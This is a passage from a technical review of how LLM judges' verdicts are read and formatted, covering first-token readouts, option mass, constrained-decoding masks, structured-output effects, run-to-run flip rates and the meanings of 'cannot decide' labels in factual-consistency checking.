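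Some mismatches came from reading the wrong token. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 models always began with a space token and Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead made the results slightly more stable when the researchers changed the questions, but the written answers were still more stable.

These models are long out of date, and the larger ones already had fewer mismatches in 2024. But newer models can have the same problem, and later studies have measured how it affects judges.

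### What a forced read returns

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (October 2026) asked five judges which of two responses to an instruction was better. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They compared 620 pairs from JudgeBench, which has technical questions, and 419 from LLMBar, which has short instruction-following tasks. The prompt asked for an answer of exactly one character. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so the researchers could count flips, in which the judge chose the other response when the order changed.

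Each verdict was read in two ways. The forced readout was whichever of the two label tokens was more likely at the first position. For the other readout, the judge could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt, and the text was searched for a decision. A pair was compliant if the judge's most likely first token was one of the two labels in both orders.

The compliance rate ranged from 0.506 to 1.000 and was hard to predict. Qwen3-8B's rate on JudgeBench was 0.506 with the labels X and Y and 0.676 with the labels 1 and 2, but its rate on LLMBar with X and Y was 1.000. Model size didn't explain the differences either. On JudgeBench, the rates of the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.663, 0.885 and 0.506.

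On the 924 non-compliant pairs, the forced read flipped 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when the judge wrote out its answer. A flip means that the readout chose the same position in both orders of the two responses. In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced read, it chose the first position. The forced read therefore mostly recorded a preference for the first position on these pairs, and using it to measure the judge's position bias would have overstated the bias.

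The problem hardly showed in accuracy, which changed by less than one point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, collection and labels, and by at most 6.7 points in the other three. The judges were close to chance on the non-compliant pairs with either readout, and a judge that always chooses the first response is right half the time when each pair appears in both orders.

The evidence comes from small judges because the study needed token probabilities that frontier models don't provide. All 924 pairs analysed are from Qwen3 models, since Llama produced only one non-compliant pair and Phi produced 18, too few to analyse.

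A judge of factual consistency sees one claim at a time, so it cannot choose by order. If it has a similar default, that default would be one of the labels, and the errors would no longer cancel out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are non-compliant, 40 of those are inconsistent, and the forced read labels all 100 "true". These claims alone would make the measured inconsistency rate four percentage points too low. The study did not test this case, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

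### When the model answers a different question

Reading only the probabilities of the permitted labels can also produce a score when the model is answering a different question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note about a longer text, followed by a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The models had to forecast how many of 100 readers of the note would answer this question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and all five numbers together about five in a trillion. When it could write freely, it wrote "A" and then "50", answering the quoted question before making its forecast. The scorer used only the first position, so it calculated a forecast from the five tiny probabilities.

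Guo and colleagues propose option mass as a test for this failure. For a prompt c, it is

μ(c) = Σ p(t | c)

where the sum covers the different first tokens t of the permitted labels, each counted once. They treat a median below 0.5 as a sign of trouble, since on at least half the items most of the probability then lies outside the labels. All nine models they tested with this prompt were below that line. The median was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Qwen3-4B, and the best of the nine, SmolLM2, reached only 0.39. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, the three smaller Qwen3 models stopped starting with answer letters.

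They also tried an answer stem, a phrase placed at the start of the model's reply for it to continue. The stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median above 0.5 for all nine models. They evaluated the forecasts by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5. The stem raised the average AUC for the same three Qwen3 models from 0.493 to 0.615. The forecasts were still poor as probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50 percent.

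The same confusion can produce wrong verdicts in grading. The evaluation toolkit OpenCompass has 131 configurations that use a language model as grader. In 27 of them, the prompt quotes a lettered question, and the program treats the first A in the grader's output as "correct" and the first B as "incorrect". Guo and colleagues ran one of these with Llama-3-8B as the grader and reordered the options in 500 cases. The grader gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the letter of the right answer was also the letter of the wrong verdict, and once when the right answer was C or D. Every response in the original order had parsed as a valid verdict, so counting parsing failures would not have revealed the problem. A source text that ends with a question, such as a survey form with "Answer yes or no", could mislead a judge of consistency in the same way.

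### A true/false self-check

Guo and colleagues found a related failure in lm-polygraph, a library of methods for estimating how far to trust a model's answers. In one method, P(True), a model judges its own answer. The prompt repeats the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and the library takes the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. The model gets no source, so this checks whether the answer is true in the world, but the same method of reading the probability could equally be used to judge consistency.

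The trouble is that the models rarely intend to write "True". On 500 MMLU questions, the likeliest next token for the three Qwen3 models was usually an answer letter. On 500 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, it was usually "(A" or "(B", the label printed in the prompt. The median option mass of "True" and "False" was at most about 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU and 5 × 10⁻⁸ on TriviaQA. Guo and colleagues compared five ways to read the self-check, and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the average AUCs for the three models:

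| Readout | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (the library's default) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| The default, with the quoted answer instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |
| "True" renormalised against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" renormalised against "(B" | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" renormalised against "B" after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The default was no better than chance on MMLU and slightly worse than chance on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, its AUC was only 0.185, so wrong answers usually got higher confidence than right ones. A short calculation explains how this can happen. If M is the option mass and R is the renormalised score, then p(True) = M × R, or

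log p(True) = log M + log R

R reflects the choice between the two labels, while M only reflects how likely the model is to write either of them. When Qwen3-4B answered an MMLU question correctly, its answer letter tended to be more probable and M tended to be smaller. R alone had an AUC of 0.674, but the default score, which mixes R with M, had 0.423. Renormalising removes M from the score, while the stem moves the readout to a position where the model is about to write one of the labels.

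Neither repair helps every model. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the AUC was 0.659 with the default, 0.618 after renormalising and 0.597 with the stem. In this model, M tended to be larger for right answers, so it happened to add useful information.

### Why low option mass is only a warning

A low option mass shows that the model was about to write something else, but the ratio of the two tiny probabilities can still depend on what the model has read. On TriviaQA, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, yet their ratio separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the labels after the stem did. In the forecasting task, the option mass was also close to zero but the renormalised score was no better than chance, so the option mass alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

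A reading test by Guo and colleagues gives another example of a usable score with low option mass. A Qwen3 model answered 240 multiple-choice questions, and the scorer looked for the answer letters either with or without a leading space. The median option mass was almost 1 without the space and below 10⁻¹¹ with it, but both versions gave the same answer for 96 percent of the questions. Adding the space apparently left the ranking of the letters mostly intact.

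High option mass does not guarantee a good score either. The prompt for G-Eval, an earlier method for rating texts from 1 to 5, ends without a space. Adding a space to each label raised the option mass for Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but all five labels then began with the same space token, so the first token could no longer distinguish them. Judges' scores must be compared with human labels to show whether they track consistency.

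### Checks before using a restricted judge

Both option mass and the compliance rate come from the next-token probabilities for the prompt and require no human labels. The compliance rate is the share of claims for which the most likely first token is a permitted label. The two measures usually agree, conflicting in only 13 of 1,024 readings by Guo and colleagues. They can differ when, for example, "True" is the most likely token with a probability of 0.35 but dozens of other first tokens share most of the remaining probability. Median option mass can also be high when a few items have very low values. After the stem, Mistral-7B had a median option mass of 0.99 in the forecasting task, but 7 of its 64 items were below 0.5 and the lowest was 0.002.

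Researchers have to measure these figures with their own prompt. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B began with a valid option letter on only 9.5 percent of MMLU questions. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, the same model had a compliance rate of 99.8 percent when judging pairs. If a hosted model returns only its five most likely tokens, the total probability of the labels among them is still a lower bound on the option mass. If it returns no probabilities, researchers can run a sample of claims without the restriction and count how many answers begin with a label.

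When these figures are low, an answer stem is the simplest repair to try. Cappelletti and colleagues used the stem "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, it raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5 to 99.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7 to 41.2 percent for Phi-4. On a test of social reasoning, Mistral-Nemo's share fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.9 percent. Researchers therefore need to repeat the checks after adding a stem, including the check for shared first tokens.

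A stem can also hide a judge's indecision about ambiguous claims. After "The claim is", the judge will probably continue with "true" or "false" even if it would otherwise have written that the source doesn't settle the matter. The option mass is then high because the stem makes other openings unlikely, so it no longer indicates whether the judge would have given a verdict without the stem. Measuring the option mass without the stem as well preserves that information.

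Another approach is to accept the first token when it is a label and let the judge write a full answer only when it is not. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, this made a full answer unnecessary for 85.5 percent of the prompts overall, and for 58.9 percent with the least compliant judge. The method is still an approximation, because a judge may open with one label and then conclude with the other. Among pairs with a compliant first token, this happened in 5.5 percent of the readable answers from Qwen3-4B, in 5.4 percent from Phi-3.5-mini, and in none of 300 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Phi's compliance rate was 97.1 percent, so a high rate doesn't rule out such reversals. Researchers can estimate how common they are by also generating full answers for a sample of the compliant claims. How much accuracy a restricted label gains or loses compared with a free answer depends on the task and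 on whether the judge can reason first.

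## How the answer format changes accuracy and repeatability

Studies disagree about what a required "format" costs, partly because the word covers several demands. The judge may have to choose its verdict from a fixed list of labels. It may have to put its answer into a structure such as JSON, a notation made of named fields. Or it may have to give the verdict at once, with no room to reason. Common set-ups combine these demands in different ways, as they would for a judge without hidden reasoning that checks "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019":

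| Set-up | Fixed labels | Structure | Room to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | no | no | yes |
| One word, with a mask | yes | no | no |
| Enforced JSON with only a verdict field | yes | yes | no |
| Enforced JSON with an explanation, then a verdict | yes | yes | yes |
| Free reasoning, then a masked verdict | yes | no | yes |

An experiment that compares free text with a single verdict field changes all three conditions at once, so if accuracy drops, the list of labels may not be the cause.

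### The same question with and without a mask

The cleanest comparisons keep the prompt the same and only switch the mask on or off. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, November 2026) did this with eleven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and five collections of texts. The models wrote a label without any reasoning. One collection was FEVER, whose labels are "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO". Some FEVER inputs exceeded 2,048 tokens, so they probably contained evidence as well as the claim, which would make the task close to judging consistency.

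On FEVER, the mask changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model, even though unreadable free answers counted as wrong. The largest change was a gain for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B: the mask corrected 1.13 percent of its answers and made 0.19 percent wrong that had been right. For seven of the eleven models, the mask changed answers from right to wrong or wrong to right on at most 0.02 percent of the claims.

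The same small model did much worse on Banking77, where it had to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The mask changed 1.66 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 11.59 percent from right to wrong, a net loss of almost 10 points. No other model gained or lost more than 0.2 points on this task. In free answers, models sometimes wrote "Answer:" or a bullet point before the label, and the readout could still find the label. Under the mask, the model had to start with the label. Many of the 77 labels share tokens, so a weak model can probably commit to a wrong label early, whereas the three FEVER labels differ in their first token.

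A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changes to individual answers. Cook and Song repeated the comparison with answers in JSON. On FEVER, the mask then changed 32.25 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's answers from wrong to right and 35.92 percent from right to wrong. About two thirds of its answers changed, but its accuracy fell by less than four points. Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, lost 6.6 points, while Gemma 4 31B's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* reports a similar effect from forced reads.

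Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, checked whether a mask would change the conclusions of a whole study. They had models label political texts, such as reports of protests and sentences from party platforms, using prompts that contained label names, definitions, labelled examples or some combination of these. They tested four changes of prompt with two models on two portions of three datasets, for 48 comparisons in total. Recomputing all 48 with a mask did not reverse any statistically significant difference, but six comparisons gained or lost significance.

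They measured performance by weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly assigned and missed labels. The mask changed this score by between −0.016 and +0.009 for Mistral-7B, and by between −0.028 and +0.040 for Llama-3.3-70B. Removing unreadable answers did not always raise the score. With a prompt that showed examples but didn't list the labels, about 16 percent of Mistral's answers on party platforms were unreadable. The mask turned all of these into valid labels, but the score fell slightly. Presumably, either most of the forced labels were wrong or the mask made some correct answers wrong. Mishra and colleagues note that it can also change answers that were already valid.

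Adding examples to a prompt with definitions was not one of the four changes, and here the mask did affect which prompt scored higher. On the development portion of the protest reports, the examples lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 0.682 to 0.641 when it answered freely, but raised it from 0.663 to 0.681 with the mask.

The wording of the labels can affect accuracy more than the mask does. In Cook and Song's averages for the nine models other than the two Llamas, accuracy across the five collections was 72.4 percent with free answers and 72.3 percent with the mask. Replacing the label names with single letters or similar one-token codes lowered it to 67.1 percent with free answers and 66.7 percent with the mask.

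Models seem to rely on a label's usual meaning, even when the prompt defines it differently. Mishra and colleagues gave each label another label's definition. On the protest reports, Mistral kept to the original label in 55.8 percent of cases and followed the new definition in 10.8 percent. In a smaller test with Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 57.0 and 24.5 percent. A judge's prompt may define "inconsistent" to include claims that the source leaves open, as in the clinic example. If models behave the same way as judges, some will apply the label only to claims that the source contradicts, despite the definition.

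### Why a mask should rarely hurt

There is a mathematical argument for the small effects. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has received a prompt x and written some reasoning R, and is about to write its answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, made of T tokens. At each position t on the way to Y*, the mask renormalises the permitted tokens by their total probability, Zₜ. The probability of sampling the correct answer becomes

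P_masked(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Zₜ is never greater than 1, so the mask either raises this probability or leaves it unchanged. When each label is a single token, the only Z is the option mass. In the earlier example with "Yes" and "No", the option mass was 0.80, so the mask makes the correct label 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as likely, whichever it is. The mask helps because without it the other 20 percent of answers count as wrong.

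The proof depends on that scoring rule, which gives no credit for a correct answer outside the expected format. The proof therefore doesn't apply where a free answer can open with "The", reach the right verdict two sentences later and still count as correct. This may explain how Llama 3.2 1B could lose 10 points on Banking77, where free answers were read more leniently. The proof also assumes that the mask permits the correct answer. If the source doesn't settle the clinic claim, a true/false mask makes a correct answer impossible.

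Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle in which a model joins the last letters of several names. Six models reasoned freely, and Qwen3-32B then extracted the answer from their reasoning. With the same prompt and reasoning, a mask on the extracted answer raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. They conclude that earlier reports of harm mostly compared different prompts and output formats, and so didn't isolate the mask's effect.

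### The dispute over structured output

Those reports began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024), which found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter format requirements reduced accuracy further. Many researchers attributed this to the decoder, which masks tokens that would break the format and so distorts the model's probabilities. They designed better ways to sample under a constraint.

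In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick attributed most of the loss to the prompt instead. They gave ten models mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks, and compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In some runs they only requested the format, and in others they enforced it with a mask. On most tasks, if a structured answer didn't parse, they searched the text for the answer, so a formatting mistake didn't automatically count as an error.

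On the reasoning tasks, requesting a format lowered the six open-weight models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, the effect was already present without a mask. The mask raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but did not raise accuracy. This conflicts less with the proof of Nguyen and colleagues than it first appears to. A mask improves the score when unreadable answers count as wrong, but it can improve the score much less when a second search can recover those answers.

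The schemas already had a field for reasoning before the answer, but structured answers were still shorter than free ones in 71 percent of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens over all cases. Right answers were most likely to become wrong where the length had changed most, in either direction. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the request for structure cuts short or redirects the visible reasoning, although a correlation with length can't prove it.

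Without enforcement, three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored between 1.2 and 2.5 points higher with structure than without it. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing a particular format can still cause a model that otherwise handles structure well to fail. Enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON caused no such loss.

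Two months later, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argued that recent closed models only seem resistant because the tests are too easy for them. On this account, a model near the limit of its ability can't spare the effort of keeping to a schema while it solves the problem. Fan tested the idea on 100 hard competition problems in mathematics with schemas of different sizes. The full schema took up 1,774 characters and had fields for the known values, the approach and each step with its verification. These are average accuracies in percent:

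| Model | Free reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 36.3 |

A schema with one reasoning field lowered accuracy by almost nothing, while the full schema lowered it by 14 to 31 points for three of the four models. Longer instructions explain only part of this drop. In a related run, Haiku scored 80.7 percent when prompted for an analysis in ordinary prose and 52.5 percent when prompted for the same analysis in JSON. On easy school problems, JSON changed each model's accuracy by at most four points.

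However, Haiku lost accuracy because about half of its JSON answers reached the output limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose from 52.5 to 84.0 percent. This largely resolves the conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's theory, because it never reached the limit and raising the limit hardly helped.

The evidence that answer format lowers the strongest models' accuracy is weak. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but that is a difference of seven problems and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Fan found a similar drop on graduate-level science questions, and the combined result was significant, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory. Fan didn't test masks that enforce a schema token by token, so the results neither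 support nor contradict Lee and colleagues' division between prompt and decoder.

None of these problems involved judging a text against a source. The closest evidence comes from Cook and Song's labelling tasks, where asking for JSON instead of plain text changed the average accuracy of free answers from 72.4 to 72.3 percent. A judge's schema usually has only two or three fields, so it should barely reduce a capable model's accuracy on short claims. Judging a claim against a long contract may be hard enough for Fan's effect to appear, but that would need to be tested separately.

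### Explanation before verdict

Whether the judge reasons before it commits itself matters more than whether its answer is in JSON. If a schema puts "verdict" before "explanation", the model chooses the verdict from the prompt alone, and the explanation can only justify a choice already made. With the opposite order, the explanation becomes part of what determines the verdict. If r stands for a possible explanation and v for a verdict, the probability of v is then

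P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

where the sum covers all the explanations the model might write. On the clinic claim, a judge that first writes "the first year ended in February 2020" is more likely to notice that 400 patients in the first year need not mean 400 in 2019.

The most dramatic example is in Fan's table, where GPT-4o solved 17.0 percent of the problems when the schema had only an answer field and 58.7 percent after Fan added a reasoning field. Leaving out the reasoning field hardly affected the two Claude models, but Fan only requested these schemas in the prompt, so those models may have written some reasoning anyway. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, the model usually skipped the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 percent.

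Delaying the formatting is another way to preserve the reasoning. In one of Fan's tests, the models reasoned in ordinary prose and converted the result to JSON at the end of the same answer. Haiku scored 82.0 percent this way, compared with 54.3 percent when it reasoned inside the full schema and 89.0 percent with no schema. Lee and colleagues used a separate call for the conversion. This significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for two, compared with answering directly in the required format. Hidden reasoning before the structured answer improved results for 43 combinations but worsened them for 11.

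For a judge, the second call extracts the verdict from the first answer, and it may supply one that the first answer never gave. Hidden reasoning avoids this risk. It also makes the order of the fields less important, because the model reasons about the claim before it writes the first field. The order also matters little for fields that contain no reasoning. When Cook and Song asked models to state their confidence in JSON, average accuracy was 71.9 percent with the confidence before the label and 72.2 percent with it after.

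None of these experiments changed only the order of the explanation and the verdict. The evidence from consistency checking itself is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped ChatGPT on one of the datasets that Luo and colleagues used in 2023. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that asking three later models to reason improved neither their agreement with human labels nor their agreement with themselves. Two of the three were reasoning models, which normally reason without being asked.

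A judge that has to explain its choice first can also run out of tokens before it gives a verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared paired answers and had to explain its choice, then give the verdict in free text. About 24 percent of its outputs, the parse failures mentioned earlier, reached the 4,096-token limit before the verdict. Such explanations normally take a few hundred tokens, and the paper attributes the long ones to repetitive, runaway text. The researchers had set the model's hidden reasoning budget to the minimum, so the failure rate is not typical of the model.

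The researchers then enforced a schema with an explanation field followed by a verdict field, and parse failures fell to about 0 percent. This order let the model keep reasoning before it gave a verdict, but it isn't clear why the schema stopped the runaway text. A mask would still allow a model to repeat itself inside the explanation field until it reached the limit. The researchers suggest that enforcing the schema somehow steered the model away from repetition. In the main experiment, at least 99.8 percent of the verdicts were valid for every judge on every test set.

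### Repeated runs

Valid verdicts can still change from one run to the next. The same researchers sent identical requests to each judge ten times, with the schema enforced and the temperature set to zero, which in principle means greedy decoding. They measured the flip rate, the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same item. If a of the ten runs favour one answer and the rest favour the other, the flip rate for that item is

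a(10 − a) / 45

because 45 is the number of pairs among ten runs. An item with a single dissenting run has a flip rate of 20 percent, and an even split gives 56 percent.

On the Arena-Hard test set, the average flip rate was 4.94 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.16 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.57 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 percent for Haiku 4.5. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 percent of items. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

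The study didn't establish the cause, but the most likely causes are in how cloud services run models. A server processes many users' requests together, which can change the rounding in its arithmetic, and some models send a token through different parts of the network depending on what else is in the batch. When two labels are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and in a written explanation one changed word can lead to a different argument. A schema enforces only the form of the answer, so it doesn't prevent these changes. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

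Flips mostly cancel out across a large collection of verdicts. If a judge checks N claims and its flips are independent, the number of "true" verdicts varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(N × f / 2), where f is the flip rate. For 1,000 claims and a flip rate of 5 percent, this is 5 claims, or half a percentage point. In the experiment, no model's overall win or loss against the reference model changed between runs. Flips matter more to a company that deletes every sentence the judge calls "false", because each deletion depends on a single verdict. Close cases like the clinic claim are probably the ones that flip.

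Those judges compared pairs of answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured repeatability on consistency itself, using SummaC, a benchmark that combines six collections of summaries with labels of consistent or inconsistent. They ran three open-weight judges three times each with sampling and measured self-agreement by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

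These values can be converted into approximate flip rates by assuming that half of a judge's verdicts were "consistent", which makes chance disagreement 50 percent. Two runs would then disagree on about 34 percent of the summaries for Llama and 11 percent for Qwen3. These rates would be lower if the labels were split less evenly. Qwen3 was probably still less stable than the judges at temperature zero, as expected with sampling. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each newer one was more repeatable.

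Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared three ways to get a final verdict. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent, and the first column includes the standard deviation between runs:

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

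They conclude that turning off sampling makes a judge repeatable but less accurate. The losses are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is doubtful that accuracy really falls. The evidence for the majority vote is stronger, with gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points, but it takes three times the computation. It can correct only errors that vary between runs, so it does not help when a judge misreads "first year" the same way every time.

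Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal how a judge reacts to different wording, which JudgeSense tested separately. It also doesn't reveal slow changes in a hosted model. Fan first measured 93.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full schema, but two later repetitions gave 60 and 63 percent, while the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which nobody outside the company can check. A researcher who tracks consistency scores over several months would need to re-run a fixed set of claims at intervals to distinguish such a change from a change in the texts.

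## What "cannot decide" can mean

A "cannot decide" option gives a judge an answer for claims with no single right label, but that answer can cover at least six situations. The examples are invented and use the earlier source, "The clinic opened in March 2019 and treated 400 patients in its first year."

| Situation | Example claim | What would settle it | Correct true/false label |
|---|---|---|---|
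| The source is silent | "The clinic is in Leeds." | More evidence | False |
| The source conflicts with itself | "The clinic treated 400 patients in its first year," when a later paragraph gives 440 | A corrected source, or a rule on which passage counts | None without such a rule |
| The source supports only part of the claim | "The clinic opened in Leeds in March 2019." | Splitting the claim in two | False |
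| The wording allows two readings | "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019." | A definition of "first year" | None until then |
| The claim cannot be true or false | "Everyone should visit the clinic." | A rule that removes such sentences before judging | None |
| The judge lacks the competence | "The median day had 31 visits," when the source includes a table of daily visits | A better judge | Whatever the table shows |

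Different causes of "cannot decide" need different remedies. Another document might show where the clinic is, but it won't help a judge that can't work out a median. A stronger model can work out the median, but no model can tell from this source what its writer meant by "first year". A researcher who sees only that a judge returned "cannot decide" on 50 claims doesn't know whether to look for more documents, rewrite the instructions or change the model.

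### Why silence has a true/false label and ambiguity does not

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define several of these situations in logical terms. Let D be the source, E knowledge about the world, s the sentence to check, and let ⊨ mean "logically implies". Their main classes are:

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s |
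| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together do not imply s |
| Out-Dependent | D does not imply s, but D and E together do |

A two-label check tests only whether D ⊨ s. D clearly does not entail the Leeds claim, because it does not give enough information to settle it. The correct label is therefore "false", which also covers claims that D contradicts.

An ambiguous sentence has at least two readings, s₁ and s₂. If D implies s₁ but not s₂, the right answer depends on the reading, and neither label is correct for the sentence as written. Ding and colleagues call such sentences Ambiguous and record the class of each reading. In one of their examples, a summary states that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. The source can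 also be ambiguous. In one news report, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary changes to "Syrian airspace". Whether the summary is right depends on whose airspace "its" refers to.

Ambiguity doesn't affect the label if every reading leads to the same one. For example, the claim "The clinic treated 900 patients in 2019" is false whether "the first year" in the source text means the calendar year or twelve months. A judge should answer "cannot decide" only if the readings lead to different labels, and a prompt can include this condition.

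Sources that contradict themselves cause a different problem. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if D contains one, every sentence is both Supported and Contradicting. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents from their collection, which avoids the problem but gives no figure for how common such documents are.

These differences matter when researchers offer a judge three labels and later merge "not enough information" with "false". If the judge also used "not enough information" for claims with two readings, the merger counts those claims as false. Researchers could avoid this by defining two separate labels, such as "not in the source" and "more than one reading", then merging only the first with "false" and counting the second on its own.

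### Lists that keep silence separate

Fact-checkers who want to know whether a claim is true in the world can't call the Leeds claim false just because one document doesn't mention the town. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a study from October, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) use a longer list. They took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved domains.

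The annotators labeled a claim "supported" if the pages supported it as of a stated date, "refuted" if the pages contradicted it as of that date, and "not enough information" if the pages did neither. They used "unevaluable" for opinions and other statements that cannot be true or false. The final labels were "supported" for 48.6 percent of the claims, "refuted" for 13.1 percent, "not enough information" for 29.2 percent and "unevaluable" for 9.1 percent.

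The annotators had an average of 9.42 pages per claim, and only two claims had none, so failed searches don't explain the 29.2 percent. Usually the pages they had didn't settle the claim, though a search beyond the approved domains might have. Both undecided labels would be more common if one annotator's doubt were enough to assign them. A single "supported" or "refuted" vote overrode any "not enough information" votes, because it came with a passage the annotator had found. "Unevaluable" became the final label only if all three annotators chose it.

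Niwa and colleagues leave out the unevaluable claims when they test models, which leaves 1,738. The share of these claims that counts as wrong depends on what happens to the 559 with not enough information:

| Treatment of "not enough information" | Calculation | Share counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merge it with "refuted" | 809 / 1,738 | 46.5% |
| Keep it as a separate label | 250 / 1,738 | 14.4% |
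| Leave those claims out | 250 / 1,179 | 21.2% |

The pages don't establish 809 of the claims, or 46.5 percent, which is the right figure for a consistency check. Reporting that 46.5 percent of the claims are untrue would be a serious mistake, because the pages contradict fewer than a third of those 809 and neither confirm nor contradict the rest.

### Two meanings of "partially supported"

Many lists also have a label for partial support, which can greatly affect a score. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered clinical questions from medical guidelines and attached word-for-word quotes to their claims. A judge decided whether the quotes fully supported, partially supported, did not support or contradicted each claim. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote gave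 the dose and the purpose but not the week, so the support was partial.

Claude Opus 5 wrote 645 claims with at least one accurate quote. The judge found 244 fully supported, 399 partially supported and 2 unsupported. The model scores 37.8 percent if only full support counts and 99.7 percent if partial support counts too. GPT-5.4 scores 76.9 and 100.0 percent, so counting partial support shrinks the gap between the models from 39 points to 0.3.

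Under the strict definition of factual consistency, the lower figures apply, but they measure consistency with the attached quotes, not with the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude had read, it found full support for another 316 claims. Most of the partially supported claims needed only more evidence to be fully supported.

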